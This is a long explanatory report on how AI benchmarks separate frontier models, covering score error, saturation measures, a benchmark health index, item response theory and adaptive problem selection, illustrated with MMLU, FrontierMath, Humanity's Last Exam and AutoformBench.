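# Small, Hard Benchmarks or Large, Broad Ones: How to Tell the Strongest AI Models Apart

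## What a benchmark score is, and what depth and breadth mean

An AI benchmark is a standard test made up of a set of problems, an answer key, and a rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers, journalists and governments use them to compare models from different companies. Frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, have become difficult to compare because they solve nearly every problem in the older benchmarks. Many designers have responded with small sets of very hard problems that experts write and check one by one. Others object that a few dozen problems cannot separate two models of almost equal strength, and prefer large sets that span many subjects. Judging between these views requires some understanding of how a score is produced and how much of it is luck.

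### Problems, answer keys and tries

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) defines a benchmark, in the broadest sense, as a set of samples plus a protocol for scoring a model on them. The paper comes from the team behind MathArena, a platform at ETH Zurich for testing models on mathematics. The samples, called "problems" in this report, may be exam questions or programming jobs that last for hours. The score is usually the share of problems the model solves.

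A benchmark's answer key determines which problems count as solved. For multiple-choice questions, the key is a list of letters. In MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the model writes its final answer in a marked box, and a program compares it with the reference answer, treating 1/2 and 0.5 as equal (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*). For Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents that work through a computer's command line, the key is a set of programs that inspect the files an agent leaves behind. The Terminal-Bench team runs these programs in a separate environment to make cheating harder.

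The protocol also limits what a model may do during the test. FrontierMath is a benchmark of research-level mathematics from Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may run Python code but must stop at one million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A score therefore depends on the test conditions as well as the model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, reports that nonstandard prompting makes comparisons between models unreliable, and that some models do worse in independent tests than in their developers' own.

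Chance also affects scores, since the same model may solve a problem on one try and fail it on the next. Evaluators can give the model a single try per problem, or run the whole set several times and average the results. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, gives single-try scores averaged over eight runs. A more generous method counts a problem as solved if any one of many tries succeeds. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two measures, using one guess for the first and 100 for the second. The difference can be large. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 scored 69% on the hardest problems of the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, although it solved every one of them in at least one of four runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to the model's reliability rather than its ability.

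A high score can also come from memory. Contamination means that test problems or their answers were in the model's training data. The AIME problems of 2024 are all over the internet, which, as *MathArena* (2025) points out, makes it hard to tell reasoning from recall. MathArena therefore tests models on new competitions as soon as the problems come out. Epoch AI keeps nearly all of FrontierMath private and has published only twelve problems. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, has a public set and a second, private set, which is used to check whether models do suspiciously well on the public one.

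### The chance error in a score

Even with clean problems and many runs, a score depends on which problems happened to get into the set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, deals with this by imagining the problems as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. The question is then how far the score on the draw is likely to lie from the score on the whole pool. The typical distance is the standard error. If a model makes one try at each of n problems and solves a share p of them, it is

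SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

FrontierMath's hardest tier once had 48 private problems, and GPT-5 Pro set a record on it by solving six of them, or 13%. With p = 0.125 and n = 48, the standard error is 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about 3% to 22%. The runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, solved five problems, a difference of 2.1 points, which is less than half a standard error. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* described the lead as not statistically significant.

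The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, so halving it takes four times as many problems. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, so the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about one point. The margins of error on its public leaderboard, roughly two points, are consistent with this.

The formula holds only if the problems are independent, and a large count can hide that they are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage may get many questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error on DROP was three times what the simple formula gave.

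Repeated runs don't make up for having few problems either. Riemann-Bench is a private set of 25 research-level mathematics problems. Garre, Knutsen and colleagues (2026), in *Riemann-Bench*, ran each model 100 times on each problem, for a total of 2,500 attempts per model, as many as in one pass through Humanity's Last Exam. The 100 runs show quite precisely how often a model solves these 25 problems, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which problems were chosen. On very small sets, the standard error formula also breaks down. A model that solves none of 12 problems gets a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that its score has no uncertainty.

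### Four meanings of depth and breadth

People in the field often call small, hard benchmarks deep and large ones broad, but they do not all mean the same thing by these words. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* refers to depth of reasoning and breadth of knowledge, so depth there concerns how hard a question is, and breadth concerns how many disciplines the test covers. In *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*, Wolfe contrasts the broad coverage of MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, with GPQA, a science test with a small number of expert-verified questions, so his distinction also involves size and checking. The two terms can therefore refer to at least four properties: the number of problems, the range of subjects, the difficulty or length of each problem, and the care spent on each.

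The number of tasks in a benchmark and the range of subjects it covers can vary independently. GSM8K is large but narrow. Its problems, about 8,500 in all, each take two to eight steps of grade-school arithmetic, and Cobbe and colleagues say a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one. Version 3.0 of Terminal-Bench had only 74 tasks, but they covered seven domains, and the files that agents had to hand in included database snapshots, chip designs, machine-checked proofs and music scores. Range also depends on how finely one divides the subjects. FrontierMath covers only mathematics, but its problems run from number theory to category theory, and few mathematicians would call that narrow.

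Difficulty is hard to define because what is hard for people can differ from what is hard for models. Epoch AI describes the difficulty of FrontierMath by how long its problems take a specialist, which is several hours for a typical problem and several days for the hardest ones. For its Apex set, the MathArena team instead went through high-school competitions from 2025 and kept the 12 problems that none of the models it tested could solve. These problems need not take people long, and some students will have solved them under exam conditions.

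Benchmarks also differ in the care taken over each question. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, had students collect MMLU's questions from free sources such as practice exams. GPQA took far more labour per question. Experts wrote each question, two other experts answered it, and three people from outside the field tried it with internet access. For Riemann-Bench, two specialists had to solve every problem without seeing the author's solution.

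Carefully checked sets tend to be small, partly because this kind of care is expensive, but they can be large. Humanity's Last Exam drew more than 70,000 submissions with the help of a $500,000 prize pool. About 13,000 of them were too hard for the models of the day and went on to human reviewers, and 2,500 questions remain. The set is fairly large, covers many subjects, was hard for models when it came out, and was reviewed by people with graduate degrees, so it doesn't fit the usual contrast between small, hard benchmarks and large, broad ones.

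The table gives the sizes of six benchmarks as of late 2026, counting only problems used for testing. The last column shows the result of the formula above for a model that solves half the problems in a single run.

| Benchmark | Problems | Subjects | A typical problem | Standard error at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 57, from school to professional level | Multiple-choice question | 0.4 points |
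| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | Dozens of academic subjects | Short-answer or multiple-choice question at expert level | 1.0 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | Grade-school arithmetic | Word problem in two to eight steps | 1.4 points |
| FrontierMath | 338 | Advanced mathematics | Hours or days of work for a specialist | 2.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | Computer work in several domains | Practical task with an eight-hour limit | 6.2 points |
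| MathArena Apex | 12 | Competition mathematics | Contest problem that models had failed | 14.4 points |

Some of these counts differ from those commonly cited. The MMLU paper gives 14,079 test questions, but the commonly used version has 14,042, according to *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Most GSM8K problems are for training, and Hugging Face's *Grade School Math 8K* lists 1,319 for testing. FrontierMath's total combines 295 problems in its three lower tiers with 43 in the top tier. Terminal-Bench lost eight tasks between versions 3.0 and 4.0, and Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* confirms the new total of 66.

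### How MMLU, MATH and GSM8K became easy

MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, was a hard test when it appeared in 2020. Guessing would earn 25%, and most models did little better. The largest version of GPT-3 reached 43.9%, compared with an estimated 89.8% for human experts. Hendrycks and colleagues thought the test would probably be "an enduring and informative goalpost". Stanford HAI reports that frontier models now match or exceed the human baseline. Even on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten answer choices instead of four, the fifteen leading models of early 2026 all scored between 87% and a little over 91%.

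MATH seemed further from being solved. In 2021, models solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of its problems. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that, if the trend continued, a model would need about 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%. GPT-3 had 175 billion, or roughly 10^11. For comparison, they gave 20 of the problems to a few university students, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right. That 90% became a reference point, though with only 20 problems its standard error is almost 7 percentage points. Garre and colleagues now put frontier models' scores above 90%.

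GSM8K followed the same pattern. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues used what they called a naive extrapolation to estimate that a model would need 10^16 parameters to score 80%. *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, more than seven million times fewer. Training on synthetic problems accounted for a good part of that result. The tracking site CodeSOTA lists recent models at about 99%.

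Both extrapolations described what size alone would achieve if methods stayed the same, and neither was a forecast. The MATH paper called for new algorithms, and the GSM8K paper proposed one, a second model that checks candidate solutions. Methods then changed well within the lifetime of a benchmark, and the pace has since picked up. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), scores were indistinguishable from zero in April 2025, and by the summer of 2026 the best models scored 90% or slightly higher. Researchers call a test saturated when the leading models cluster near the highest score it allows.

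### Who relies on scores

A benchmark can be good enough for one user and useless for another, because they need different things from the score. Regulators, and others who worry about misuse, need an absolute measure of whether a model can do a task, and care little about which model ranks first. They depend heavily on a correct answer key and on problems that no model has seen. A leaked problem that all the models remember may not change the ranking, but it raises every model's score.

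Developers want to know whether this year's model improves on last year's, and a small set of problems is often enough to show this. The rise from nearly zero to 90% on FrontierMath's top tier is unmistakable with 43 problems, even if each score is off by several points. *Beyond Benchmarks* acknowledges that its proof-writing competitions, which have between 6 and 12 problems each, can track the field's progress but cannot reliably compare one model with another.

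Buyers are in the hardest position, because they need to rank a few models that may be very close. In an invented example from Miller, a firm has to choose between two models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, while Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on a programming test and by 2.7 on a test of grade-school mathematics in several languages. Only Galleon's lead is larger than chance would readily produce, even though Dreadnought wins two of the three tests, and by wider margins. This is because MATH has 5,000 test problems, while the programming test has 164 and the third test's 2,500 questions are translations of the same 250. Stanford HAI expects buyers to give more weight to cost, speed and reliability as the leading models become closer in ability. Buyers who still want to choose by ability need a test whose error is smaller than the gap between the models.

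## When top scores can no longer be told apart

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, who examined 60 language-model benchmarks in 2026, call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores cluster near the highest score observed so far and no longer show which model is better. They use the highest observed score because nobody knows the highest possible score in advance. Errors in the answer key, for instance, can put 100% out of reach.

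### Saturated, stagnant or too hard

Many people use "saturated" more loosely, for any test with very high scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a statistical study of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, uses the word in both senses. In one passage, a benchmark is saturated once scores pass 90%; in another, it is saturated when the standard deviation of scores among models of the same period approaches zero. A benchmark can meet the first criterion but not the second, because high scores on a very large test may still differ enough to rank the models.

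A benchmark can still tell models apart after they pass human level. Human experts are estimated to score 89.8% on MMLU, so two models scoring 90% and 92% would both be above that level. With 14,042 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 0.34 points, and the two-point gap is nearly six times as large. The test therefore still separates the two models, provided the questions are independent and the answer key is sound. Models' scores on a task can also become too close to tell apart long before any of the models does it as well as a person.

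Stagnation is when the top models' scores bunch together below the maximum. On LiveBench, a benchmark that regularly replaces its questions to limit contamination, the top five models in the 2026 study scored within 1.1 points of each other, at about 79%. About a fifth of the test was still unsolved, but the scores gave almost no basis for ranking the models.

Stagnation is common in some kinds of task and rare in others. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, sorted benchmarks into code, mathematics, question answering and writing, and applied the saturation measure of Akhtar and colleagues to each. All but one of the writing benchmarks were highly saturated, and most of those had top scores well below the maximum. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores. Majumdar attributes this difference to a ceiling on each task,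 set by how far the prompt determines the right output. A proof is either valid or not, whereas the best ending for a story depends partly on the reader, so no model can work it out from the prompt. The pattern fits this explanation, but it would also fit inconsistent marking, which is more likely for essays than for mathematics.

Tests can also fail to separate models because they are too hard, which is called the floor effect. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tested twelve models on Indian financial regulation, illustrates this. Twelve models form 66 pairs, and a problem that k of them solve separates k(12 − k) of those pairs: 36 if half the models solve it, 11 if only one does, and none if they all fail. A test that every model fails therefore can't rank them, just like a test that every model passes. MathArena's Apex set started at this floor by design, and FrontierMath's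 hardest tier was close to it in April 2025.

A test on which all current models score near zero will become useful later, unlike one on which they all score near the maximum. Better models will start to solve its problems, and for a while their scores will separate them well. Until then, the test doesn't help anyone choose between current models.

### The saturation index step by step

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues take the best and the fifth-best model on a benchmark's leaderboard and compare the gap between them with its chance error. Call the two scores p₁ and p₅, and the number of problems n. The calculation first replaces n with a smaller effective size, its square root:

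m = √n

The standard error of the gap combines the errors of the two scores, using m in place of the real number of problems:

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/m + p₅(1 − p₅)/m )

The gap divided by this standard error gives a ratio, and the index follows from the ratio:

R = (p₁ − p₅) / SE

Index = exp(−R²)

If the first and fifth models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. If the gap between them equals one standard error, the index is 0.37, and at two standard errors it is 0.02. Index values of 0.7 or more count as high saturation, and values of 0.9 or more as very high.

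Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth 93% on a test of 500 problems. The effective size is the square root of 500, or about 22, which gives a standard error of 7.1 points. The two-point gap is 0.28 times the standard error, so the index is 0.92, which is very high. The table shows how much this result depends on the number of problems and on taking the square root.

| Problems in the test | Size used in the formula | Standard error of the gap | Ratio R | Index |
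|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 22 (square root) | 7.1 points | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 500 (full number) | 1.5 points | 1.33 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 100 (square root) | 3.4 points | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 (full number) | 0.3 points | 5.96 | Practically 0 |

If the calculation used all 500 problems in the test instead of the effective size, the same scores would indicate low saturation rather than very high saturation. The result therefore depends as much on the choice of effective size as on the scores.

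Some reduction is justified, partly because problems are often related, but taking the square root is a drastic way to allow for this. On DROP, Miller's correction for shared passages tripled the standard error, while the square-root rule would multiply it by almost ten.

A second reason is that luck alone separates the scores of equally strong models, and the gap between the highest and lowest of five scores is typically larger than the gap between two. If the models' errors were independent, the highest and lowest scores would differ on average by about 1.6 standard errors of a two-model gap. In the 500-problem example the gap is only 1.33 ordinary standard errors, so five equally strong models could easily have produced it. The verdict of very high saturation is right here, and the figure of 0.17 would be misleading.

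The rule is too strict for very large problem sets. On the 10,000-problem test, a gap of six ordinary standard errors is far too large to be luck, but the index is still 0.70, on the border of high saturation. The rule works tolerably for sets of a few hundred problems but is too lenient for tiny ones. Five equally strong models on a 30-problem test would typically get an index of about 0.6, which counts as moderate saturation.

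The index also gives the same value at both ends of the scale. On 500 problems, scores of 7% and 5% produce 0.92, as do 95% and 93%, because p(1 − p) is symmetrical. A high index shows that the top models are bunched, but readers need the scores themselves to see whether the models are at the ceiling, at the floor or somewhere between. If all five models score zero, the formula divides zero by zero and the index is undefined.

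The index varies widely across real benchmarks. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. LiveBench reached 0.99. LiveCodeBench, a programming test that keeps adding new problems, had a gap of 3.9 points and an index of 0.77. Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions, had a gap of 11.4 points and an index of 0.22.

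### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. Akhtar and colleagues recorded 14 properties of each benchmark and tested six hypotheses about what makes a benchmark saturate sooner.

| Expected to saturate sooner | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public test sets | 56 public, 4 private | No visible difference |
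| English-only tests | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | More saturated, but also older on average |
| Tests not written by people | Expert, crowdsourced and synthetic sets | Expert-curated sets less saturated at similar ages |
| Closed-ended answers, such as multiple choice | 28 closed, 31 open | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more popular tests | All, by age and citations | Slight rise with age; no clear effect of citations once age is taken into account |
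| Tests built from templates | 14 templated, 46 not | No significant difference |

Saturation was only weakly related to a benchmark's age. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, against 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the difference was not statistically significant. If the study's three age groups were about equal in size, each would hold some 20 benchmarks, and the standard error of the difference would be around 16 points, more than the difference itself. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, therefore treats the trend as only suggestive. In a regression that considered several properties together, however, age and test set size were the two most consistent predictors of saturation.

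The result for private test sets has attracted attention because many designers rely on secrecy. Akhtar and colleagues advise them not to count on it alone as a long-term defence. That advice is sensible, but four private benchmarks are too few to show that secrecy has no effect. If two of the four were saturated, a 95% confidence interval for the true saturation rate would run from about 7% to 93%. Secrecy also protects the meaning of a high score, whether or not the top models end up close together, and the index cannot measure that benefit.

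Expert-curated sets were less saturated than others of similar age, which gives some support to designers who prefer a small number of carefully written problems. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, still separated models after years of use. But it is hard to attribute this to the experts' care in particular. BIG-Bench Hard consists of tasks chosen because earlier models did worse on them than the average human rater, so its difficulty may be a better explanation than its curation for why it lasted.

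The scores behind the index come from public leaderboards, which differ in their test conditions and may leave out recent models. Developers tend to drop old benchmarks from their reports, so a leaderboard can stop gaining new entries. The top five on MATH-500 in the study included o3, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Opus 4, all released in 2025. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500. It adds that a missing score doesn't prove saturation, since a developer may also leave out a test because of cost or marketing.

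An error in the number of questions also changes the saturation index. GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test, has 198 questions, but the study's data list 564. With the scores given there, the correct count would raise the index from about 0.80 to 0.88, though both values indicate high saturation.

### Why larger sets look less saturated

Akhtar and colleagues found that larger benchmarks were less saturated, though part of this association comes from the formula for saturation. They conclude that designers should increase the resolution of their tests, and adding problems is one of several ways to do this.

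In the worked example, raising the number of problems from 500 to 10,000 lowered the index from 0.92 to 0.70, although the same two models still scored 95% and 93%. For any given pair of scores, quadrupling the number of problems squares the index, which turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.7 into 0.49. A study that looks for a link between the index and the number of problems will therefore tend to find one, because the index is computed from that number.

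The finding may still be true. More problems do reduce chance error, and a fixed gap is easier to detect on a larger test, but this follows from arithmetic and doesn't require a study of 60 benchmarks. The reported association cannot show whether large benchmarks have some further advantage, for example because they contain a wider mix of difficulties and so keep models spread out for longer. Small sets also produce wider gaps by chance, which lower their index, so the net bias is hard to estimate from leaderboard totals.

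Comparing benchmarks at equal size would give better evidence. Researchers could draw 200 problems at random from each benchmark, compute the index on that sample, and repeat the draw many times. If samples from the larger benchmarks were still less saturated, size could not be the direct cause. This test requires results for each problem, which leaderboards seldom publish. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) makes a related criticism of the index, that comparing leaderboard scores does not reveal what inside a dataset causes saturation.

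Another approach would measure spread without using the number of problems. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), for instance, uses the normalised gap between the best and the median model, and excludes four benchmarks where that gap was below 0.05. A comparison based on such a gap would have to subtract the spread produced by chance, or small benchmarks would look better than they are. The most convincing test would be whether the order of the top models on a large benchmark predicts their order on new problems of the same kind better than the order on a small benchmark does. If it did, that would be evidence of the large benchmark's greater discriminative power that does not depend on the index.

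### A health score that leaves out size

A different measure avoids the circularity but has the opposite weakness. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects scores on 158 benchmarks from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. It rates each benchmark by a weighted sum of three parts with nearly equal weights.

The first part, discrimination, combines the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the range between the best and worst model with the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of all scores. The second part, anti-saturation, is mostly one minus the average score, with strong models weighted more heavily, plus a small adjustment for how fast scores have been rising. The third, impact, reflects how many capable models report a result on the benchmark.

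None of these formulas includes the number of problems, so a small benchmark can score higher than a much larger one. HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, got the highest possible value for separating pairs of models. Only four models had reported scores, and those scores were so close together that the 2% threshold was smaller than the value of a single problem. Two models therefore counted as different if one solved just one more problem than the other. AIME 2025, with 30 problems, scored 0.69 for discrimination, while Humanity's Last Exam, with 2,500 questions, scored 0.66.

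Discrimination in this sense also covers all models, including weak ones, whereas the saturation index covers only the top five. This may explain their different results on LiveCodeBench. The benchmark was highly saturated according to the saturation index, but version 6 ranked sixth out of 158 in the health ranking, with scores that varied by 47 points between the 10th and 90th percentiles. A benchmark can spread out the whole field very well and still fail to separate the top models, which are the ones that someone choosing between frontier models needs to compare.

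The health score is also too high for tests on which models score near zero. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such scores can mean plenty of headroom and little discrimination, which is why they keep the two parts separate. But headroom alone still raises the combined score. A test on which every model scored zero couldn't tell any of them apart, yet it would get full marks for anti-saturation and therefore at least 0.357 overall, well above the 0.250 that MMLU received.

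The two measures do agree on some clear cases, such as Humanity's Last Exam, which ranks first for health and has low saturation. The health score is more useful for finding benchmarks where scores still have room to rise, and the saturation index for checking whether today's top models score too closely to rank. Neither replaces directly calculating the error in the score gap between two particular models.

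### When saturation means mastery

Akhtar and colleagues point out that when a valid test of a clearly defined skill saturates, with scores converging near the top, the models may have mastered that skill. A model that solves nearly all of GSM8K can do grade-school arithmetic, provided it has not memorised the answers. Regulators can use such a result, even though it no longer helps to rank the models.

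Models that have all mastered a test can still differ in ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and several other institutions, examined how models reach their correct answers. The researchers took problems that the three strongest models from one six-month period had all solved, and collected transcripts of newer models that also solved them. They then used these transcripts to try to predict how well each newer model would do on harder problems. They couldn't use the scores for this because every answer in the sample was correct.

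In the best method, a language model compared transcripts in pairs. Its prediction error, averaged over 16 models and four fields, was about a fifth of the error from assuming that each new model was as able as the average older one. Three other methods, including one that scored each transcript on its own, did not do significantly better than that assumption. So models with the same perfect score on the easy problems still differed in ability, and their transcripts contained signs of the difference.

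The method is not yet a dependable way to keep old benchmarks useful for longer. In mathematics and science it failed to beat the simple assumption in four of the ten half-year periods tested, and it underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which worked through problems in a way the older reference models had not. It also depends on access to the models' reasoning, which developers of closed models often hide. Without that access, the prediction error in coding, cybersecurity and science rose three- to fourfold.

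## How much one problem reveals about a strong model

A benchmark score gives every problem the same weight, but problems differ widely in how much they reveal about a particular model. Item response theory quantifies these differences. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that in educational testing, where the theory originated, it lets examiners compare students who took exams of different difficulty. AI researchers apply it by treating models as the students.

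### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The theory gives each model an ability, θ, and each problem a difficulty, b, on a common scale. In the two-parameter version, each problem also has a discrimination parameter, a. The chance that a model solves a problem is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals its ability. As ability rises above the difficulty, the chance climbs towards 100% along an S-shaped curve, and the discrimination parameter, a, sets how steep the curve is. A model whose ability is one unit above a problem's difficulty solves it 62% of the time if a is 0.5, 73% if a is 1, and 88% if a is 2.

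Researchers can't observe these values directly, so they estimate them from a grid showing which models solved which problems. They search for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make those results most probable. The units are arbitrary, so only differences between values matter.

The one-parameter version assumes that every problem's curve is equally steep. A third parameter raises the bottom of the curve, because weak models sometimes guess right on multiple-choice questions. A fourth lowers the top of the curve, for problems that even excellent models get wrong because the question is vague or the answer key is faulty.

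### The information in one answer

Fisher information measures how much the result on a problem narrows the estimate of a model's ability. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, define it as the square of the curve's slope divided by the variance of the result. The slope is how strongly the chance of success responds to ability, and the variance is how much luck blurs a single result. In the two-parameter version the slope is a·p(1 − p) and the variance is p(1 − p), which gives

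I = a² p(1 − p)

A problem gives the most information, a²/4, when the model solves it half the time. If the model solves it 99% of the time, p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.0099, and an equally steep problem gives about 1/25 as much information. Information from separate problems adds up, so one can calculate how many easy problems are needed to replace 100 well-matched ones.

| Chance that the model solves each problem | p(1 − p) | Problems needed to match 100 at 50% |
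|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 156 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 526 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 2,525 |
| 99.9% | 0.0010 | about 25,000 |

Easy problems separate strong models poorly, even though the standard error of a score shrinks as the score nears 100%, because the gap between the models' scores shrinks faster. On 1,000 problems, the standard error is 1.6 points for a score of 50% and 0.3 points for a score of 99%. Suppose one model is 0.2 units more able than another and every problem has a discrimination of 1. On well-matched problems the two would score 50% and 55%, a gap 2.2 times the standard error of the difference. On easy problems they would score 99.0% and 99.2%, a gap only 0.4 times the standard error of the difference.

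Under this formula, a problem is most informative when its difficulty is close to the model's ability. One that the model solves 1% of the time is as uninformative as one that it solves 99% of the time. Doubling the discrimination parameter quadruples the information at the peak but reduces it further away. Two units from the peak, a steep problem with a discrimination of 2 carries less information than a gentler one with a discrimination of 1 (0.07 against 0.10). The LessWrong post *a benchmark is a sensor* describes the resulting trade-off for a whole test. A test whose problems are about equally difficult is very sensitive within a narrow range of ability, and varying their difficulty widely covers more models but measures each one less precisely.

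Multiple-choice questions provide less information because a correct answer may be a guess. With four options and a 25% chance of guessing right, a problem whose difficulty equals the model's ability provides 0.15a² of information, compared with 0.25a² if guessing is impossible.

### AutoformBench: 153 useful tasks out of 341

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of a test can go unused, even when it is new and hard. The team, mostly at Meta, took 341 theorems from 24 advanced mathematical sources. Experts wrote each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Nine frontier models then tried to prove the theorems, with a budget of up to $200 per task.

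All nine models solved 129 of the tasks and no model solved another 59, so only the remaining 153 can help rank the nine. GPT-6 Astra alone solved 66 of those, which puts it far ahead but doesn't help rank the other eight. At most 87 tasks, about a quarter of the test, can do that.

Three of the models solved almost the same number of tasks: Fable 5 solved 181, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 180 and Gemini 3.7 Flash 179. Arnal and colleagues also ran Gemini three times on a sample of 72 tasks, and it solved 38, 36 and 38. Another run of the full test could easily put the three models in a different order.

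The repeated runs also show that few tasks are near a 50% success rate for any one model. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each got the same result in all three runs on 69 of the 72 tasks. Most tasks are either well within a model's reach or well beyond it, and only tasks whose difficulty falls between two models' abilities can rank them. A designer who wants to separate close models needs many tasks in that gap, but can't know exactly where it lies before testing the models.

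### Choosing problems for their information

If most problems reveal little about strong models, a small selection might rank them as well as the full set, or even better. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea using the results of twelve models on 41,871 problems from eleven benchmarks, including MMLU, MATH and GSM8K. It fitted the four-parameter version to these results with a pair of neural networks, one for models and one for problems, a method called PSN-IRT.

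Next, they ranked the models by their scores on different selections of problems. They compared each ranking with a combined one from Chatbot Arena and OpenCompass Arena, where people judge models' answers. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Tau is 1 when two rankings fully agree and about 0 when they are unrelated.

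| Problems used | Agreement, strong models only | Agreement, weaker models included |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 at random | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 with the highest discrimination | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 400 with the highest Fisher information | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 with the highest Fisher information | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Choosing problems by information helped most among the strong models, as the theory predicts. Choosing by discrimination alone worked much less well. The strong models all scored the same on the 1,000 problems with the highest discrimination, because those problems separate weak models from strong ones but are too easy to separate the strong ones from each other.

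The evidence for the 0.90 is weak, however. The values for strong models are multiples of 1/21 or very close to them, which suggests that the comparison covered only seven models, or 21 pairs. If so, the full set agreed with the human judges on 13 pairs and the best selection on 20. The judges may have rewarded style as well as correctness. Zhou and colleagues also chose the problems using results from a group of models that included the ones they ranked, so the experiment doesn't show that the selection would work for new models.

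The fitted values help explain why the full set did so badly. The difficulty of the hardest problems rarely exceeded 1, while the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3. Leaving aside guesses and flawed questions, a model with an ability of 3 would have a 99% chance of solving a problem with MMLU's average difficulty (−0.84) and average discrimination (1.20).

Difficulty also mattered more than steepness when Zhou and colleagues compared whole benchmarks. MATH had the steepest problems on average but was one of the two least informative per problem, at 0.0004. GPQA Diamond had the least steep problems and was the most informative, at 0.0014.

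But these are averages per problem, and GPQA Diamond has only 198 problems. Multiplying each average by the number of problems gives a total of about 0.28 for GPQA Diamond and about 11 for MMLU, which has 14,042 problems with an average of 0.0008. MMLU's total is about forty times as large, even though its problems reveal less on average. This calculation assumes the problems are independent and takes the fitted values at face value, which is risky for strong models. Still, it shows that harder problems don't necessarily make up for a small set.

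### Fitting the test to the model

No single selection of problems can suit both weak and strong models, so some researchers let the test adapt. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, called Fluid Benchmarking. The researchers first estimated each problem's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 earlier models. The system gives a new model one problem at a time. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the remaining problem with the highest Fisher information at that estimate. A model that keeps succeeding soon gets harder problems.

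Hofmann and colleagues tested adaptive problem selection on six open models, using between 61 and 94 saved versions from each model's training. Among other things, they measured how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same skill. With ten random problems and ordinary percentage scores, the prediction was off by 20.0 places on average. With ten adaptively chosen problems scored using item response theory, it was off by 10.1. More than half of that improvement came from the scoring method, which cut the error to 14.1 places even with random problems.

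Choosing the problems adaptively did more to reduce noise. With 500 problems per benchmark, scores varied about half as much between successive saved versions of a model as they did with random problems and percentage scores. Scoring with item response theory alone brought no improvement. Adaptive selection also reduced the number of mislabelled MMLU questions, from nearly one per session under random selection to about one in every hundred sessions.

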